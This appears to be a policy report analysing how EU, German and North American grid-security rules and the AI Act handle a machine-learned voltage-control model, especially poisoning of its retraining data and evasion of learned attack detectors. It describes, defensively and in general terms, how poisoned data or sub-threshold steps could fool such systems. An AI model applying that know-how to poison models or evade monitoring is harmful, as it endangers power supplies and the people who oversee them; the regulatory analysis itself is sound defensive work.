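Under the electricity code, a company must report a serious cyber-attack within four hours of becoming aware that it is reportable. The code defines a cyber-attack as a malicious act, but the slides in *Network Code on Cybersecurity (NCCS)* tell companies to treat an uncertain cause as malicious. An unexplained bad proposal would therefore still move to the next stage of classification, where the company estimates the potential impact in gigawatts and ignores the event if that impact is low.

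The last stage, severity, fits a poisoned model badly. Severity rises with the attackers' access to the company's assets. It is low while they are only trying to get in, high once they have limited access to at least one asset, and critical when they spread to more assets or appear able to destabilise the company. The contractor's employee never tried to get into the TSO's network, which suggests low severity, but could make the TSO's own software propose harmful actions, which suggests critical severity. An official who classified the attack by its effects would have to send a report within four hours, while one who looked for signs of access would not. Adding one more example to the classification method, of an attack through a trained model, would settle the question.

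A separate duty may do more good here. Once the code binds them, companies must tell their national incident response team about threats with a possible cross-border effect if the information would help others prevent an attack. If the TSO discovers the poisoning, this duty would lead to a warning for other TSOs that bought the same model, and they could check how it handles those two types of outage before a storm causes them. Until then, according to ENTSO-E's *Network Code on Cybersecurity*, a company that files a NIS2 report and thinks cross-border flows could be affected should alert its authority.

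### The three versions

NIS2 imposes the same duties for versions A, B and C, but the measures should differ because they must be proportionate. For version A, a TSO could justify using ordinary server security and checking the warnings against the full simulation. Reporting is hardest for version A, because a poisoned model would fail by not issuing warnings. The TSO would notice only when a voltage left its range without an alarm, and might attribute the problem to the grid.

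Version B leaves a record if the TSO stores each proposal with its inputs. NIS2 does not specify what these logs must contain, but the TSO has to explain the likely cause in its final report, which is a good reason to keep the logs.

With version C, a wrong output moves equipment without anyone's approval, so severe disruption is easier to foresee and there is much stronger reason to test with altered readings. The code's severity scale also works better, since someone who can steer version C can act on the TSO's assets even without entering its network. These points apply whether or not the TSO calls the model AI, but they depend on its risk analysis including the retraining archive, because whoever can change the archive can change what version C does three months later.

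## What does German critical infrastructure law (KRITIS) add?

KRITIS is short for *Kritische Infrastrukturen*, the German term for facilities whose failure would leave much of the population without an essential service. Germany implements NIS2 and the CER Directive through KRITIS law, which in places goes further than the directives. Operators of critical facilities must run systems that detect attacks, and the government can forbid them to use products from manufacturers it distrusts. KRITIS law also sets the thresholds, in megawatts and gigawatt-hours, above which grids count as critical. The European Commission's draft guidelines tie the AI Act's high-risk class to that status, so whether a vendor has to make its voltage model resistant to tampering may depend on these thresholds.

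### When a grid counts as critical

A company comes under German KRITIS law if it has decisive influence over a facility of considerable importance for supplying the public. The main statute is the KRITIS-Dachgesetz ("umbrella act"), which implements the CER Directive and is the first part of the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). Its general benchmark is 500,000 people supplied by one facility. The Interior Ministry converts this into thresholds by ordinance, taking into account how much other sectors depend on the service and whether alternatives exist.

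The solar industry association lists the thresholds of the older ordinance in BSW's *FAQ zu NIS-2 und KRITIS-Dachgesetz im Energiesektor* (2026):

| Facility | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Power plant | 104 MW |
| Plant approved for primary reserve, which corrects the frequency within seconds | 36 MW |
| Plant contracted to restart a dead grid (black start) | None, so every such plant counts |
| Transmission or distribution grid | 3,700 GWh a year |

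The threshold is stricter for plants than for grids. The grid threshold of 3,700 GWh a year works out to 7,400 kWh for each of 500,000 people, which must include industry's consumption. A plant at the 104 MW threshold that ran every hour of the year would produce about 911 GWh, or roughly 1,800 kWh per person, which is closer to what households alone use.

The Interior Ministry's draft of a new ordinance, the *Referentenentwurf* of 26 May 2026, keeps the 500,000-person method that Germany has used since 2016. According to the law firm CMS's *KRITIS Ordinance*, the draft adds new types of facility, such as batteries from 104 MW and the installations that connect power plants to the grid. The energy association bne (2026) objects that the draft measures these connections in megavolt-amperes, a unit that also includes reactive power. At the usual power factor of 0.9, 104 MVA corresponds to 93.6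 MW, so a substation could count as critical when the plant behind it does not.

The Interior Ministry can declare an electricity facility critical even if it is below the threshold, or not critical even if it is above it. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates energy networks, proposes candidates. Luther's *KRITIS-DachG Enters into Force* (2026) points out that the limits of the ministry's power to add facilities are unclear.

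### Which rules are in force

Three statutes apply to an electricity grid, and the ordinance that connects them was late.

| Law | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BSI Act, as rewritten by the NIS2 implementation act | Cybersecurity of companies in critical sectors | In force since 6 December 2025 |
| Energy Industry Act, section 5c | Cybersecurity of energy networks and plants, through the Network Agency's IT security catalogue | In force, with a new catalogue in preparation |
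| KRITIS-Dachgesetz | Resilience against all hazards, chiefly physical ones | In force since 17 March 2026 |
| New KRITIS ordinance | Which facilities are critical | Not yet adopted on 24 August, expected in the autumn |

The BSI Act, named after the federal cybersecurity office, is Germany's general cybersecurity law, but the Energy Industry Act applies to grids instead. *Kundeninfo Energiewirtschaftsgesetz*, from the certification company TÜV Nord, explains that the existing catalogue is based on ISO 27001 and its counterpart for energy control systems, ISO 27019, and that section 5c now also covers aggregators, which control many small plants from one place. An aggregator that uses a learned dispatch program therefore has security duties of its own.

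Until the new ordinance takes effect, the BSI Act's old definition of a critical facility still applies, and the older ordinance determines which facilities meet it. Under the draft of the new ordinance, facilities that reached the thresholds in 2025 become critical under the KRITIS-Dachgesetz on the day the ordinance takes effect.

Parliament changed the KRITIS-Dachgesetz again within five months, through a statute on fraudulent acknowledgements of paternity (Born, 2026, *Doch keine NIS2-Registrierungslücke; Kuriose Änderung am KRITIS-Dachgesetz*). The change removed the registration date of 17 July 2026 without setting a new one, which the security expert Manuel Atug called a breach of EU law. If the act's original intervals applied and an ordinance took effect on 1 January 2027, operators would have to register by 1 April, complete a first risk analysis by January 2028 and have resilience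 measures in place a month later. By then the AI Act's high-risk rules would already apply.

A Cybersecurity Act is also on its way. Seyfferth (2026) reported on 16 November, in *Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz mit 375 Stellen*, that the Bundestag had passed it and that the federal government plans 375 posts for it. The act appears to be the plan in *Mehr Sicherheit im Internet* (Bundesregierung) to widen the powers of the BSI and the federal police forces.

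### Failures without an attacker

Most measures that the KRITIS-Dachgesetz names are physical, such as fences, access controls and emergency power, but the risk analysis it requires is broader. At least every four years, an operator must consider natural, technical and human-caused risks to the availability of its service. A voltage model that misjudges an unfamiliar grid condition is a technical risk, so the law gives the TSO a reason to include it in the analysis, which the EU's electricity code does not.

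The reporting duty also covers such a failure. The act defines an incident as an event that considerably impairs a critical service or could do so, unless it is purely a cybersecurity incident. If version C moves tap changers wrongly during an unusual storm and nobody has tampered with it, the TSO would probably have to report this within 24 hours, even if the grid held. A detailed report would follow within a month.

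### Attack detection that may itself be learned

Since 1 May 2023, German law has required operators of critical infrastructure to use attack detection systems. Under the old BSI Act, quoted in *Systeme zur Angriffserkennung* (Hunsänger, 2025), these systems must continuously and automatically record and evaluate suitable parameters from live operation. They should also be able to identify and avert threats and provide remedies for disruptions. The rewritten BSI Act keeps the duty, and the Energy Industry Act had a parallel one for grid operators of any size.

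The wording favours machine learning without mentioning it. A control centre produces far more network traffic and measurements than staff could read, and a program that learns what normal operation looks like can flag deviations nobody wrote a rule for. Such a program is vulnerable to the same attacks as other learned models. If an intruder is already in the network during training, the program may learn to treat the intruder's traffic as normal. An attacker who knows roughly how the program works can also keep each step below its alarm threshold.

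The sentence on identifying threats uses *sollten* ("should"), while the one on recording data uses *müssen* ("must"). The duty therefore only weakly addresses this problem, although a detector that is easy to deceive arguably fails to "identify threats". The BSI's 2022 guidance on the duty grades operators on how completely they log events, detect attacks and respond to them. A high grade shows that the process is well organised, but it does not measure how often the detector misses disguised attacks. The AI Act does not fill this gap, because its high-risk class excludes tools used only for cybersecurity.

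If the detector can also cut a substation's connection automatically when it suspects an attack, an attacker may only need to trigger a false alarm to leave the control centre without data from that substation. The tool then acts on the grid much as version C does, even though the operator bought it as a security product.

The duty can also protect the voltage model. If the TSO feeds the model's inputs, outputs and weight files into its detection system, it gets an automatic record that neither NIS2 nor the AI Act specifies for grids. An investigator could then see whether the weights changed on a day without a scheduled retraining. However, the law lets the operator choose "suitable" parameters, so a TSO that monitors only its network traffic would probably also comply.

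### What the proof of compliance shows

Operators must prove that they follow the security catalogue, and grid operators have done so with a certificate based on ISO 27001. The certificate is normally valid for three years, with a smaller audit each year. A TSO that retrains its voltage model every three months deploys 12 versions in that time. The auditor checks whether the company has a change procedure and follows it. If that procedure classifies retraining as routine data maintenance, all 12 versions can pass without anyone testing them against altered readings.

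The KRITIS-Dachgesetz requires operators to prove their physical resilience as well as their cybersecurity. Under the new section 5f of the Energy Industry Act, the Network Agency can write a separate catalogue of requirements for physical resilience, demand a certificate based on an audit, and inspect a company at any time, with or without outside experts. It chooses which companies to check by risk and size. Both catalogues could miss a machine learning component, because a failure in unfamiliar weather is not a cyberattack and the model is not a physical asset. The agency writes both catalogues, so it could close this gap by asking operators in either one how they test models that influence switching.

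The IT security catalogue is the better place for a test for learned components. *Cybersicherheit im Energiesektor* (2025) explains that the planned section 5c would set minimum contents for the catalogue, while the Network Agency would write it in consultation with the BSI. The agency could then add the test without a new statute, and the test would bind the operator whether or not the model counted as high-risk under the AI Act.

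### Could a model be a critical component?

Germany introduced rules on critical components in 2021, during a dispute over Chinese suppliers of mobile networks. Under the 2021 definition, an IT product is a critical component if it is used in critical infrastructure, its disruption could cause that infrastructure to fail or be considerably impaired, and the law has designated it, or a function it performs, as critical. The Interior Ministry can prohibit the use of such a component if its manufacturer is not trustworthy, for example because a foreign government controls the company. The BSI Act of 2025 keeps both the concept of critical components and the power to prohibit them.

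Version C could meet the first two conditions because it is software in the control centre and a wrong tap movement can hasten a voltage collapse. Version A would have difficulty meeting the second, since its failure disrupts the grid only if the operators rely on it. Whether the law covers any of the three versions depends on the designation. A learned program that performs voltage control could be covered without any mention of AI if the law names voltage control as a critical function, but if the law names only hardware, the program is not covered, however dangerous it is.

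Training data fits the definition badly. The vendor's simulated outages never enter the TSO's control centre, although they shape what the model does there. The TSO does hold its own archive, but that is a record and not a product with a manufacturer. A ban aimed at manufacturers would not reach the bribed contractor who poisoned a few training examples, and the vendor in that case could be entirely trustworthy. It is also unclear who manufactures a model that the TSO has retrained several times.

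Once the new ordinance applies, the KRITIS-Dachgesetz will also require operators to register the types of critical components they use and report changes within two weeks. This information goes only to the BSI. Because the duty concerns types, operators would have to report a new model but probably not retrained weights. The act lists fines of up to €100,000 for other registration failures but none for failing to provide this information.

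The older ordinance counted software and IT services necessary for a critical service as facilities in their own right, whereas the KRITIS-Dachgesetz lists sites, installations, machines and devices. A vendor that ran a voltage model for several grids from its own data centre could perhaps have been the operator of a critical facility under the old definition, but it would find it easier to argue that it is not one under the new law.

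### What the authorities have published, and who supervises

The BSI has worked on AI security for years, though mostly outside the energy sector. Its 2021 criteria for AI cloud services, known as AIC4, include tests of a model's robustness against attacks. They are for cloud providers, so a TSO that runs the voltage model on its own server does not have to use them. In December 2025 the BSI joined the American, Australian and other cybersecurity agencies in publishing principles for integrating AI into operational technology. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks, justify the use of AI, test it and keep people able to intervene, but the principles are not binding.

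The Network Agency has run a help desk on the AI Act since July 2025. It also had the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST study how IT security incidents affect energy supply, as the institute announced in *Systemische Folgeabschätzung von IT-Sicherheitsvorfällen in der Energieversorgung für die Bundesnetzagentur* (2026). That work could help set priorities because it starts from the consequences of a failure rather than the type of software.

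PwC Legal's *KRITIS im Ernstfall* (2026) notes that the AI Act applies alongside KRITIS law wherever an operator uses AI. The digital ministry's draft implementing law of September 2025 would make the Network Agency the general market surveillance authority for the AI Act. The agency is already responsible for electricity under the KRITIS-Dachgesetz and for the IT security catalogue.

If the draft's allocation holds, the Network Agency would know both which electricity facilities are critical and which infrastructure systems are registered as high-risk. The civil protection office, which registers critical facilities, informs the agency about each one in the electricity sector. The agency could ask a critical grid operator which learned models it uses and compare the answer with the national register of high-risk infrastructure systems. This would make it easier to find a vendor that had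 wrongly treated its model as unregulated.

### How designation decides whether the AI Act applies

The draft guidelines include a condition that the user be a "critical entity", which is the CER Directive's term. The KRITIS-Dachgesetz uses the term "operators of critical facilities" and identifies most of them by threshold, without a decision on each company. The two terms should cover the same companies, because the ministry must report the number of such operators to the Commission. The guidelines would be clearer if they confirmed that crossing a national threshold is enough to meet the condition.

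Without the new ordinance, no German grid could become critical under the KRITIS-Dachgesetz by reaching a threshold, so on the Commission's reading even a national TSO might not yet have been a critical entity in August 2026. This does no harm until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply in December 2027. If the ordinance were still missing then, a vendor could argue that no voltage model in Germany was high-risk unless the ministry had individually designated the operator. A court would probably resist the argument, since the AI Act's definition of critical infrastructure does not depend on designation.

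A grid's designation as critical can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. A distribution grid that delivers 3,750 GWh a year may fall below the threshold when a large factory closes, and would then lose its designation after the next reference date. The ministry may also exempt a grid because others could take over its service. On the Commission's reading, either event would remove the model from the high-risk class, even though the model could do the same damage to the remaining customers.

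### Version C at a large and a small distribution operator

Distribution companies run many of the transformers whose tap changers a learned controller would move. Suppose a vendor sells version C to two of them. The large one delivers 6,000 GWh a year, and the small one, a municipal utility, delivers 300 GWh. At 7,400 kWh per person, these amounts correspond to about 810,000 and 40,000 people. The example assumes that the new ordinance keeps the 3,700 GWh threshold and that the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

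| Rule | Large operator | Small operator |
|---|---|---|
| IT security catalogue | Applies | Probably applies |
| KRITIS-Dachgesetz | Applies | Only if the ministry designates the grid |
| AI Act under the draft guidelines | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| AI Act on its wording alone | High-risk | Arguably high-risk |

Judging by past practice, the catalogue would apply to the small operator. VKU (2025), the association of municipal utilities, notes that the old law covered plants only above the KRITIS threshold but set no threshold for grid operators. The operator would therefore need a security management system, and probably attack detection, but its vendor would not have to meet the AI Act's requirement to resist tampering.

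One argument for this difference is that a failure in a small grid affects fewer people, and a utility with a handful of control-room staff can't test a neural network the way a large company can. But the utility's lack of expertise is also a reason to require more from the vendor. A small grid may also be easier to attack. If attackers had to alter about half the voltage readings, as in the tests by Song and colleagues, they would need to alter only six in a grid with 12 measured substations.

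The threshold also doesn't account for several grids failing together. If 20 such utilities buy version C from the same vendor, together they deliver 6,000 GWh, as much as the large operator. Even if each utility retrains the model on its own data, an attack developed on one copy may work on others, since attacks on grid models have often transferred between similar networks. The ministry's power to designate individual grids does little to fix this, because its criteria include the operator's market share but not the vendor's.

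## How do the NERC CIP standards treat a model that changes when retrained?

Of the four legal systems, the CIP standards have the most detailed rules on changing a control-room computer. A utility must record the programs, network ports and security patches on its important machines, authorise every change to them and check afterwards that its security controls still work. Retraining a model can leave the programs, ports and patches unchanged, so a utility can often put a model that behaves differently into service without triggering the rules.

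### Who writes and enforces the standards

Industry drafting teams write the standards under NERC's direction, companies vote on them, and FERC approves the result or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to address a subject but usually leaves the wording to NERC. NERC and six regional organisations audit the companies and can impose penalties of more than $1 million a day for each violation. In Order No. 919, its March 2026 decision on new versions of the standards, FERC (2026) notes that it can also enforce the standards itself and counts about 1,673 US companies that must comply.

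The first number in a standard's name identifies its subject and the second its version, so CIP-010-4 is version 4 of the standard on configuration changes. Order No. 919 approved new versions of 11 standards, including CIP-010-5. The *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional organisations, gives 1 July 2028 as the date they take effect. Utilities can stay on the old versions until then.

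### Does the voltage model meet the 15-minute test?

The 15-minute test for a BES Cyber System applies to each device in the system, which NERC's glossary calls a BES Cyber Asset. The 15 minutes start when the device operates incorrectly or fails to act when needed, regardless of when an attacker broke in. The company must also ignore redundancy, so a device still counts as a BES Cyber Asset even if other equipment could take over.

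If a North American transmission operator runs the voltage model in its control centre, Version C easily meets the test because a wrong command moves a tap changer almost at once. Version B probably meets it too, since an operator can accept a harmful proposal within a minute. The guidance attached to CIP-002, the standard on classifying systems, supports this reading. It lists voltage control and situational awareness as relevant functions, and situational awareness includes EMS alarms.

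Version A is harder to classify because the harm comes from a missing warning. In the 2003 blackout, the first line failure that FirstEnergy's stalled alarms missed came 27 minutes before the next, so a utility could argue that even that alarm failure took effect too slowly to meet the test. Alarms are usually part of the EMS, which qualifies anyway because of its control functions, but a separate warning model has none.

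The model's location may determine whether the CIP requirements apply. If its server shares a protected network with the EMS, NERC classes the server as a Protected Cyber Asset, and many of the same requirements apply. NERC also treats redundancy differently from the European Commission's draft guidelines, which tend to exclude a warning tool if it is one precaution among several. A North American utility would have trouble arguing that its full simulation makes version A unimportant.

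The server on which the utility retrains the model fails the 15-minute test for all three versions, although it determines how the model will behave. If the server breaks down, the control room keeps using the old weights. If an attacker poisons the archive stored on it, the poisoned data does not affect the model until the next retraining, up to three months later. Most of the CIP requirements therefore do not apply to the server unless the utility puts it on the protected network.

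### High, medium and low impact

CIP-002 requires companies to sort their BES Cyber Systems into three classes. High impact covers the main control centres, such as those of larger transmission operators and of reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across wide areas. Medium impact covers smaller control centres, substations at 500 kilovolts or more, and power plants of at least 1,500 megawatts at one site. The remaining BES Cyber Systems are low impact. The voltage model would usually be in the same class as its control centre.

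Most BES Cyber Systems are low impact and face fewer requirements, as FERC noted when it approved a new version of CIP-003, the standard that covers them. In January 2026, NERC published its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap*, a review of whether the standards still match the risks. In it, NERC acknowledges that even the new version leaves many basic controls, including configuration management, out of the low-impact requirements. A utility that ran version C on a low-impact system would therefore have no CIP duty to record changes to its code or weights.

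### One retraining, step by step

Suppose version C runs at a high-impact control centre, where the rules are strictest, and an attacker has poisoned part of the data archive. An engineer copies three months of state estimates, tap positions and breaker positions to a training server on the office network. The model trains overnight, and the engineer then copies the new weights, a single file, to the control-room server, where the program loads them.

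The table lists the standards the utility would have to consider. The first four are in force, but NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition for Approval* lists those versions for retirement. CIP-015 is new, and Ontario will enforce it from 1 October 2028, according to *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026), a schedule from IESO, the province's grid operator.

| Standard | Subject | Does it register the new weights? |
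|---|---|---|
| CIP-011-3 | Information about protected systems | No |
| CIP-013-2 | Risks from suppliers | Only when the utility buys a model or an update |
| CIP-007-6 | Patches, malware and logins | Only if a vendor releases them as a security patch |
| CIP-010-4 | Changes to software and ports | Depends on how the utility packages them |
| CIP-015-1 | Traffic inside the protected network | It may register the file transfer |

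CIP-011 covers information that could help someone gain access to a BES Cyber System or threaten its security, such as network diagrams and lists of addresses. Archived voltages alone probably don't qualify, but a detailed description of the control centre's systems does. The standard protects the confidentiality of this information but does not require the utility to check whether the records are accurate, so it would not help against the poisoned archive. It also leaves open whether weights trained on protected information are themselves protected, which would matter if a model leaked part of the grid's layout.

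CIP-013 requires a utility to assess the risks of what it buys and to address certain subjects in procurement, including the disclosure of known vulnerabilities and checks that software is authentic. The list does not include training data, but a utility could add it. The standard binds the utility because NERC has no authority over vendors. It has little effect on the retraining described here, because the utility's own engineer does the work without buying anything.

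In September 2025, FERC ordered NERC to strengthen the supply chain rules within 18 months of the order taking effect. The new rules must also cover certain network-connected equipment, which should include Protected Cyber Assets such as a server for version A. A requirement to ask about training data would fit naturally in these rules.

Under CIP-007, the utility must check for new security patches at least every 35 days and then install them or plan another way to reduce the risk. As with vulnerability handling under NIS2, a weakness in a model's weights may never produce a patch to evaluate. Retraining might remove the weakness, but the standard does not treat retraining as a repair. CIP-007 also requires protection against malicious code, which is useful because some model file formats can carry code that runs when a program opens the file. Poisoned weights are only numbers, so a virus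 scanner would not normally flag them.

CIP-015 requires the utility to watch traffic within its protected network for unusual activity, which means comparing current traffic with normal behaviour. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* contrasts this with CIP-010, which uses a list of what each machine contains. Monitoring under CIP-015 could expose an intruder who copies a weights file to the server at an odd hour from an unfamiliar machine. An engineer's quarterly transfer of new weights would look normal, whatever the file contained.

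### Are weights software?

Of the CIP standards, CIP-010 comes closest to covering retraining. It requires a utility to keep a baseline for each system that lists its operating system or firmware, its commercial, open-source and custom software, its open network ports and its security patches. The baseline does not list data, although NERC's glossary treats the data in a device as part of the device, which makes a model's weights part of the protected system.

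Two utilities that retrain the same model can have different duties, depending on how the model is packaged. If the vendor builds the weights into the program and raises the version number, the baseline changes and the utility has to follow the change procedure. If the program loads its weights from a separate file, the version number stays the same and the utility can treat the retraining as a data update, though it can also choose to list the file as custom software.

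If a change does alter the baseline, the utility must authorise it, update the baseline within 30 days and verify that the change has not weakened the controls that CIP-005 and CIP-007 require, such as the network perimeter and the login rules. At a high-impact control centre, the utility must also test the change before putting it into service, normally in a separate test environment.

The test that CIP-010 requires for an update covers only security controls. The utility has to show, for example, that the update opened no extra ports and left logging switched on. A model that had learned to move transformer taps the wrong way during a storm would still pass if those controls were intact. Comparing the old and new weights on historical cases would be sensible, but CIP-010 does not require it.

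The rule on checking where software comes from has a similar limit. According to *CIP-010-4 R1* (Ferris, 2025), slides from the Texas regional organisation, a utility must verify the source and integrity of software when it changes the operating system, commercial or open-source software, or security patches, if a method for doing so exists. Custom software is not on that list, so weights that the utility trained itself fall outside the rule even if the utility lists them in the baseline. When a vendor supplies the weights, the check can show that the file is the one the vendor sent, but not whether a contractor tampered with the vendor's training examples.

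For high-impact systems, the utility must also check for unauthorised changes to the baseline at least every 35 days. If the baseline doesn't include the weights file, an intruder could replace the file without this check detecting it. Adding the file's checksum to the baseline would take almost no effort and would let the utility detect any unauthorised replacement. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents. It would not reveal that a model the utility had installed itself was poisoned, because that model's checksum would match the recorded one.

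### What Order No. 919 changes

The new versions adapt the standards to virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several simulated ones. The current rules assume that a program sits on a particular machine, but virtual machines can appear, move and disappear automatically, which makes a fixed list for each one hard to maintain. NERC therefore added terms such as Virtual Cyber Asset and widened change management beyond the fixed baseline. Companies may keep their present set-up.

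In its 2026 guide *Virtualization in the CIP Environment*, the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the most significant operational changes under CIP-007 and CIP-010, the two standards that matter most for installing retrained weights. FERC's order does not mention machine learning. According to FERC, the new versions concentrate on security objectives and let companies choose how to meet them. A utility could therefore put any file that determines a controller's behaviour under change management, or it could decide that the objective is to keep the security controls intact and that new weights do not affect them.

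Virtualisation may make retrained models easier to track. Developers often ship learned models in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. If a utility builds a new container with the weights inside each time it retrains a model, it can identify, store and restore each version as separate software. An investigator could then recover the weights that were in use on the day of a failure. But this depends on the utility's practice, since a container can also load its weights from an outside file.

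FERC objected to one part of NERC's proposal. Under the current rules, a company that cannot meet certain requirements for technical reasons must apply for an exception. NERC wanted to replace this process with the phrase "per system capability", which lets a company decide for itself that its system cannot perform a required action, document the reason and choose another safeguard. NERC's example was a "black box" device with few settings. A vendor's sealed appliance containing a machine learning model could fit that description if, for example, it could not log access attempts.

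The exception would excuse the appliance from that security requirement. It would not cover the model's accuracy or resistance to tampering, because the standards set no requirements for either.

FERC accepted the phrase but found that NERC had not defined when companies could use it. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria, collect reports from companies that rely on the exception and send FERC a yearly summary. The summary must describe the types of systems involved. If NERC's categories are detailed enough, it could show whether companies are using the exception for learned devices. The first summary is due in the middle of 2029, 12 months after the new versions become mandatory. Companies may adopt the new versions early, and the first of three dates for doing so was in late November 2026.

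### Models that run in the cloud

Order No. 919 does not address cloud services, in which a company rents computing power in someone else's data centre. The manufacturer GE Vernova asked FERC to address them, but FERC replied that they were outside the scope of the proceeding. This is a problem for learned models, which often need more computing power than a utility owns. ERCOT already reports that CIP compliance limits its use of the cloud. NERC's Roadmap lists AI among the areas where cloud systems that support grid operations are spreading fastest.

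NERC is exploring a separate set of standards, the "100-series". Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes it as a parallel, more flexible framework for cloud and third-party environments that could also affect audits and vendor contracts. The Roadmap recommended raising the cloud project from medium to high priority. Buchanan's slides for NERC, *CIP Roadmap* (2026), report that NERC had done so by July and that the drafting team was meeting in person every month. An informal comment period ran until 21 August, so the new standards were still at an early stage.

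Retraining is harder to track when the model runs in the cloud. A utility that runs the model on its own server knows when the weights change. A cloud provider could retrain or replace the model on its own schedule, and the utility might find out only when the model's warnings started to look different. The utility cannot record a change in its baseline if nobody reports it. The 100-series could fix this by requiring cloud contracts to give utilities notice of each new model version and access to the old one. This requirement would be much easier to add now than after utilities have signed long contracts.

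### How NERC scored the risk of a poisoned voltage model

NERC has considered attacks on learned components. In 2024 it published a non-binding white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. In July 2025 it asked the industry to rank 34 security risks for the Roadmap. NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) gives an example of each. In its example of an attack on AI tools, poisoned data make "autonomous voltage monitoring systems" move several transformers' tap changers back and forth until the grid becomes unstable and customers lose power. This scenario is close to version C with a poisoned archive.

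The survey drew 88 responses, 43 of which indicated fatigue with the number of risks. Respondents ranked attacks on AI tools 18th. NERC then cut the list to 22 risks but kept this one. NERC staff and regional experts scored each remaining risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood, impact and existing protection, with a higher protection score lowering the overall score.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Existing protection | Score | Final rank |
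|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 4.00 | 4.67 | 2.57 | 10.3 | 1 |
| Cloud compromise | 3.75 | 4.00 | 2.57 | 8.3 | 6 |
| Smaller solar, wind and battery plants | 3.50 | 3.00 | 1.71 | 7.2 | 14 |
| Attacks on AI tools | 2.25 | 3.33 | 2.29 | 4.5 | 21 |
| Regulatory lag | 1.50 | 3.33 | 2.29 | 3.0 | 22 |

NERC appears to calculate each score by multiplying likelihood by impact, then reducing the result to account for existing protection. For AI tools, 2.25 times 3.33 gives about 7.5, which is reduced to 4.5. NERC rated their impact higher than that of attacks on the smaller plants, so AI tools rank low mainly because of their likelihood rating. If that rating were 3.5, the same as for attacks on those plants, AI tools would score about 7 and the two risks would rank next to each other.

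NERC's likelihood score is the average of four marks: historical precedent, known attack techniques, ease of compromise and exposure. A risk with no precedent gets the lowest mark for precedent, and techniques known only from academic work get the lowest mark for technique. NERC did not publish the separate marks, but the attacks on grid models described so far were simulated, so this method would tend to rate them as unlikely however well they worked. A single real attack could raise the score sharply.

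This is a defensible way to rank risks when money and staff are limited. Criminals steal passwords every day, while few utilities let a learned model move tap changers. NERC also warns that its scores are only rough indicators of high, medium or low risk. But precedent is a poor guide to a technology that companies are only beginning to install. Within months, Swissgrid's tool went from recommending actions to taking them.

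NERC also removed a relevant risk involving falsified data from synchrophasors, which are meters that timestamp their readings by satellite so that operators can compare distant parts of the grid. In NERC's example, the false data distort a state estimator's output and trigger unnecessary protective actions. NERC gives only general reasons for the risks it removed, such as strong existing protection or low estimated likelihood. The omission matters for the voltage model because that model starts from the state estimate.

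### What the Roadmap recommends

NERC compared the 22 risks with 16 types of control in a matrix. The matrix links attacks on AI tools to only one control, incident response playbooks, which help once the tap changers have started to oscillate. It does not link them to change management or supplier controls, although both could help against poisoned data if NERC extended them to model weights and training records.

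None of the recommendations proposes a standard for AI. NERC's priorities are multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems, the cloud project, and protection for data sent over public telecommunications networks. Protecting those data would help the voltage model most. CIP-012 currently protects data only between control centres, but readings from substations often cross telephone companies' networks using old protocols that lack encryption and integrity checks. Someone with access to such a network could falsify the measurements used in the state estimate. A study on extending the protection began in June 2026.

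NERC also plans to keep monitoring risks from large loads, aggregators and electric vehicle chargers as they grow, but AI tools are not on that list.

### Reporting an attack on a model

If the poisoned model made the tap changers oscillate, the utility might have to report it under CIP-008. A company must report a cyber incident that has compromised or disrupted a high- or medium-impact BES Cyber System within one hour of deciding that the incident is reportable, and an attempt by the end of the next day. Earlier rules covered only successful compromises that disrupted the grid's functions. FERC ordered NERC to widen them in 2018, according to the consultant's article *Four Years In*, which counts just three reported attempts for 2024.

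This small number is weak evidence about attacks on models. CIP-008 covers malicious acts and suspicious events, so it applies only if the utility at least suspects an attacker. Operators who saw tap changers moving back and forth would probably switch version C off, call the vendor and treat the problem as a malfunction. EOP-004, a reliability standard outside the CIP series, requires reports of large losses of load whatever the cause, but a smaller disturbance caused by a poisoned model could fall outside both standards.

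The utility would also need evidence to suspect that a malfunction was caused by tampering. CIP-007 requires control centres to keep logs of security events, such as logins and malware alerts, for 90 days, which is about the interval between two retrainings of the voltage model. By the time somebody suspected that the archive had been tampered with, the utility might have no record of who had changed it. The logs also do not have to include the model's inputs or earlier versions of its weights.

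## Who has the duty to test the model?

The AI Act puts the duty to test on the provider. That can be the vendor, the company that builds the model into other software, or the transmission system operator, depending on whose name is on the product and who last changed it. NIS2, German KRITIS law and the CIP standards impose duties on the grid operator, but none clearly requires it to test how a model behaves.

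Suppose a vendor trains the voltage model on simulated outages and on archives from several grids, and sells it as a pre-trained component. An integrator builds the model into an EMS and sells the EMS under its own name. A TSO that is a critical entity buys the EMS, uses the model as version C and retrains it every three months on its own data. The sale takes place after December 2027, so the high-risk rules apply.

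### The name on the product

The integrator is most likely the provider in this chain, because it sells the complete system and the vendor has sold only a part. Article 16 makes the integrator responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, including testing before the sale. The integrator also needs written procedures for testing before, during and after development, but Article 17 lets it decide how often to run the tests. If the system turns out not to comply, the integrator must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

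Small differences in the deal change who has these duties. If the vendor had sold version C as a finished high-risk system, an integrator that put its own name on it would become the provider, unless a contract allocated the duties differently. An integrator that resold it under the vendor's name would be only a distributor, which has to check that the CE mark, declaration of conformity and instructions are present but does not have to test anything.

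In the chain described here, the integrator is responsible for a neural network it did not train, so Article 25(4) requires it and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the suppliers will provide. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, these suppliers include companies that contribute to training, retraining or testing a model.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the European regulation think tank CERRE, points out a weakness in the article, which provides only for agreements between the provider and each supplier. A provider cannot make an agreement with a company it doesn't know. In the earlier example of poisoned training data, the bribed employee worked for the vendor's contractor. The integrator has no contract with that contractor and may not know it exists.

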